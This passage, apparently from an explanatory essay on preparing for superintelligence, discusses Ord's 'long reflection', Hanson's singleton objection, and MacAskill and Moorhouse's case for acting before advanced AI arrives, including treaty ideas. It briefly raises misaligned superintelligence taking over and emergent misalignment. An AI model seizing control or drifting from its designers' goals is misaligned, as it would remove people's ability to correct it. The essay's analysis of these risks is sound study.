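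The procedure's designers don't need to know today whether its result would include an archive of our ancestors' lives, but they do need to build a machine whose final goal is, and remains, to carry out the procedure. That requires predicting one successor's final goal very exactly. The experts who failed to foresee emergent misalignment were predicting something much simpler. The procedure also assumes that people's improved wishes would agree on enough to act on, which depends on how much reflection brings different people's wishes closer together. And the designers must decide whose wishes count and what "the people we wished we were" means, which could change the result.

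The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill would have people do the thinking instead. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend as long as it needs, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future would be best. Humanity would take irreversible steps, such as remaking human nature, only after this "long reflection."

The long reflection assumes more about people's motives over time, though it doesn't require a perfect machine. People would have to keep wanting to wait, and then follow the conclusion they reached. They would also have to avoid changing their desires so much in the meantime that nobody at the start would recognise their conclusion as an answer. For a 500-year reflection to have a 90 per cent chance of finishing unbroken, the chance that someone breaks it in any given year must be below about one in 4,700.

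Hanson has objected that holding everyone back for so long would take a very strong world government. This would in effect be a singleton, and its rulers might prefer the reflection never to end.

### Leaving it to the successors

If the successors will be much better at solving problems than we are, it may seem best to leave the hard questions to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a version of this view. It holds that the only task that matters before superintelligence arrives is making it share people's aims, because it can deal with everything else if they succeed, and will take over and make their other preparations irrelevant if they fail.

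MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left for more capable AI. If AI will soon make drug discovery far quicker, searching for new drugs by hand today is mainly useful for the years before that happens. But they argue in their paper for Forethought that other problems will arrive before AI can solve them. For example, a small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. A more capable system might later be able to work out exactly how to restore the balance of power, but the group would control that system too.

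Opportunities can also close before a superintelligence exists to use them. Governments are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and the last major agreement on outer space has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. New treaties take years to negotiate. People who will hold office during the transition may need to understand the issues before it starts, because they won't have time to learn them then.

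MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the shortage of time by imagining the past century's events happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, he and the others would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

Other opportunities exist only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could agree now that whichever of them gets superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. That preference makes sense if each additional share is worth less than the one before. If a share's value grows with its square root, for example, the guarantee is worth √20,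 or about 4.5, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × √100, or 2. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

This argument works even if nobody knows the winner's final goals, as long as the winner will probably prefer more power to less. The agreement must also still bind the winner after it has superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machines built to enforce treaties might keep the agreement binding even if both sides came to regret it. But such machines could also make a bad agreement permanent, including one that prevented the successors from correcting their ancestors' mistakes.
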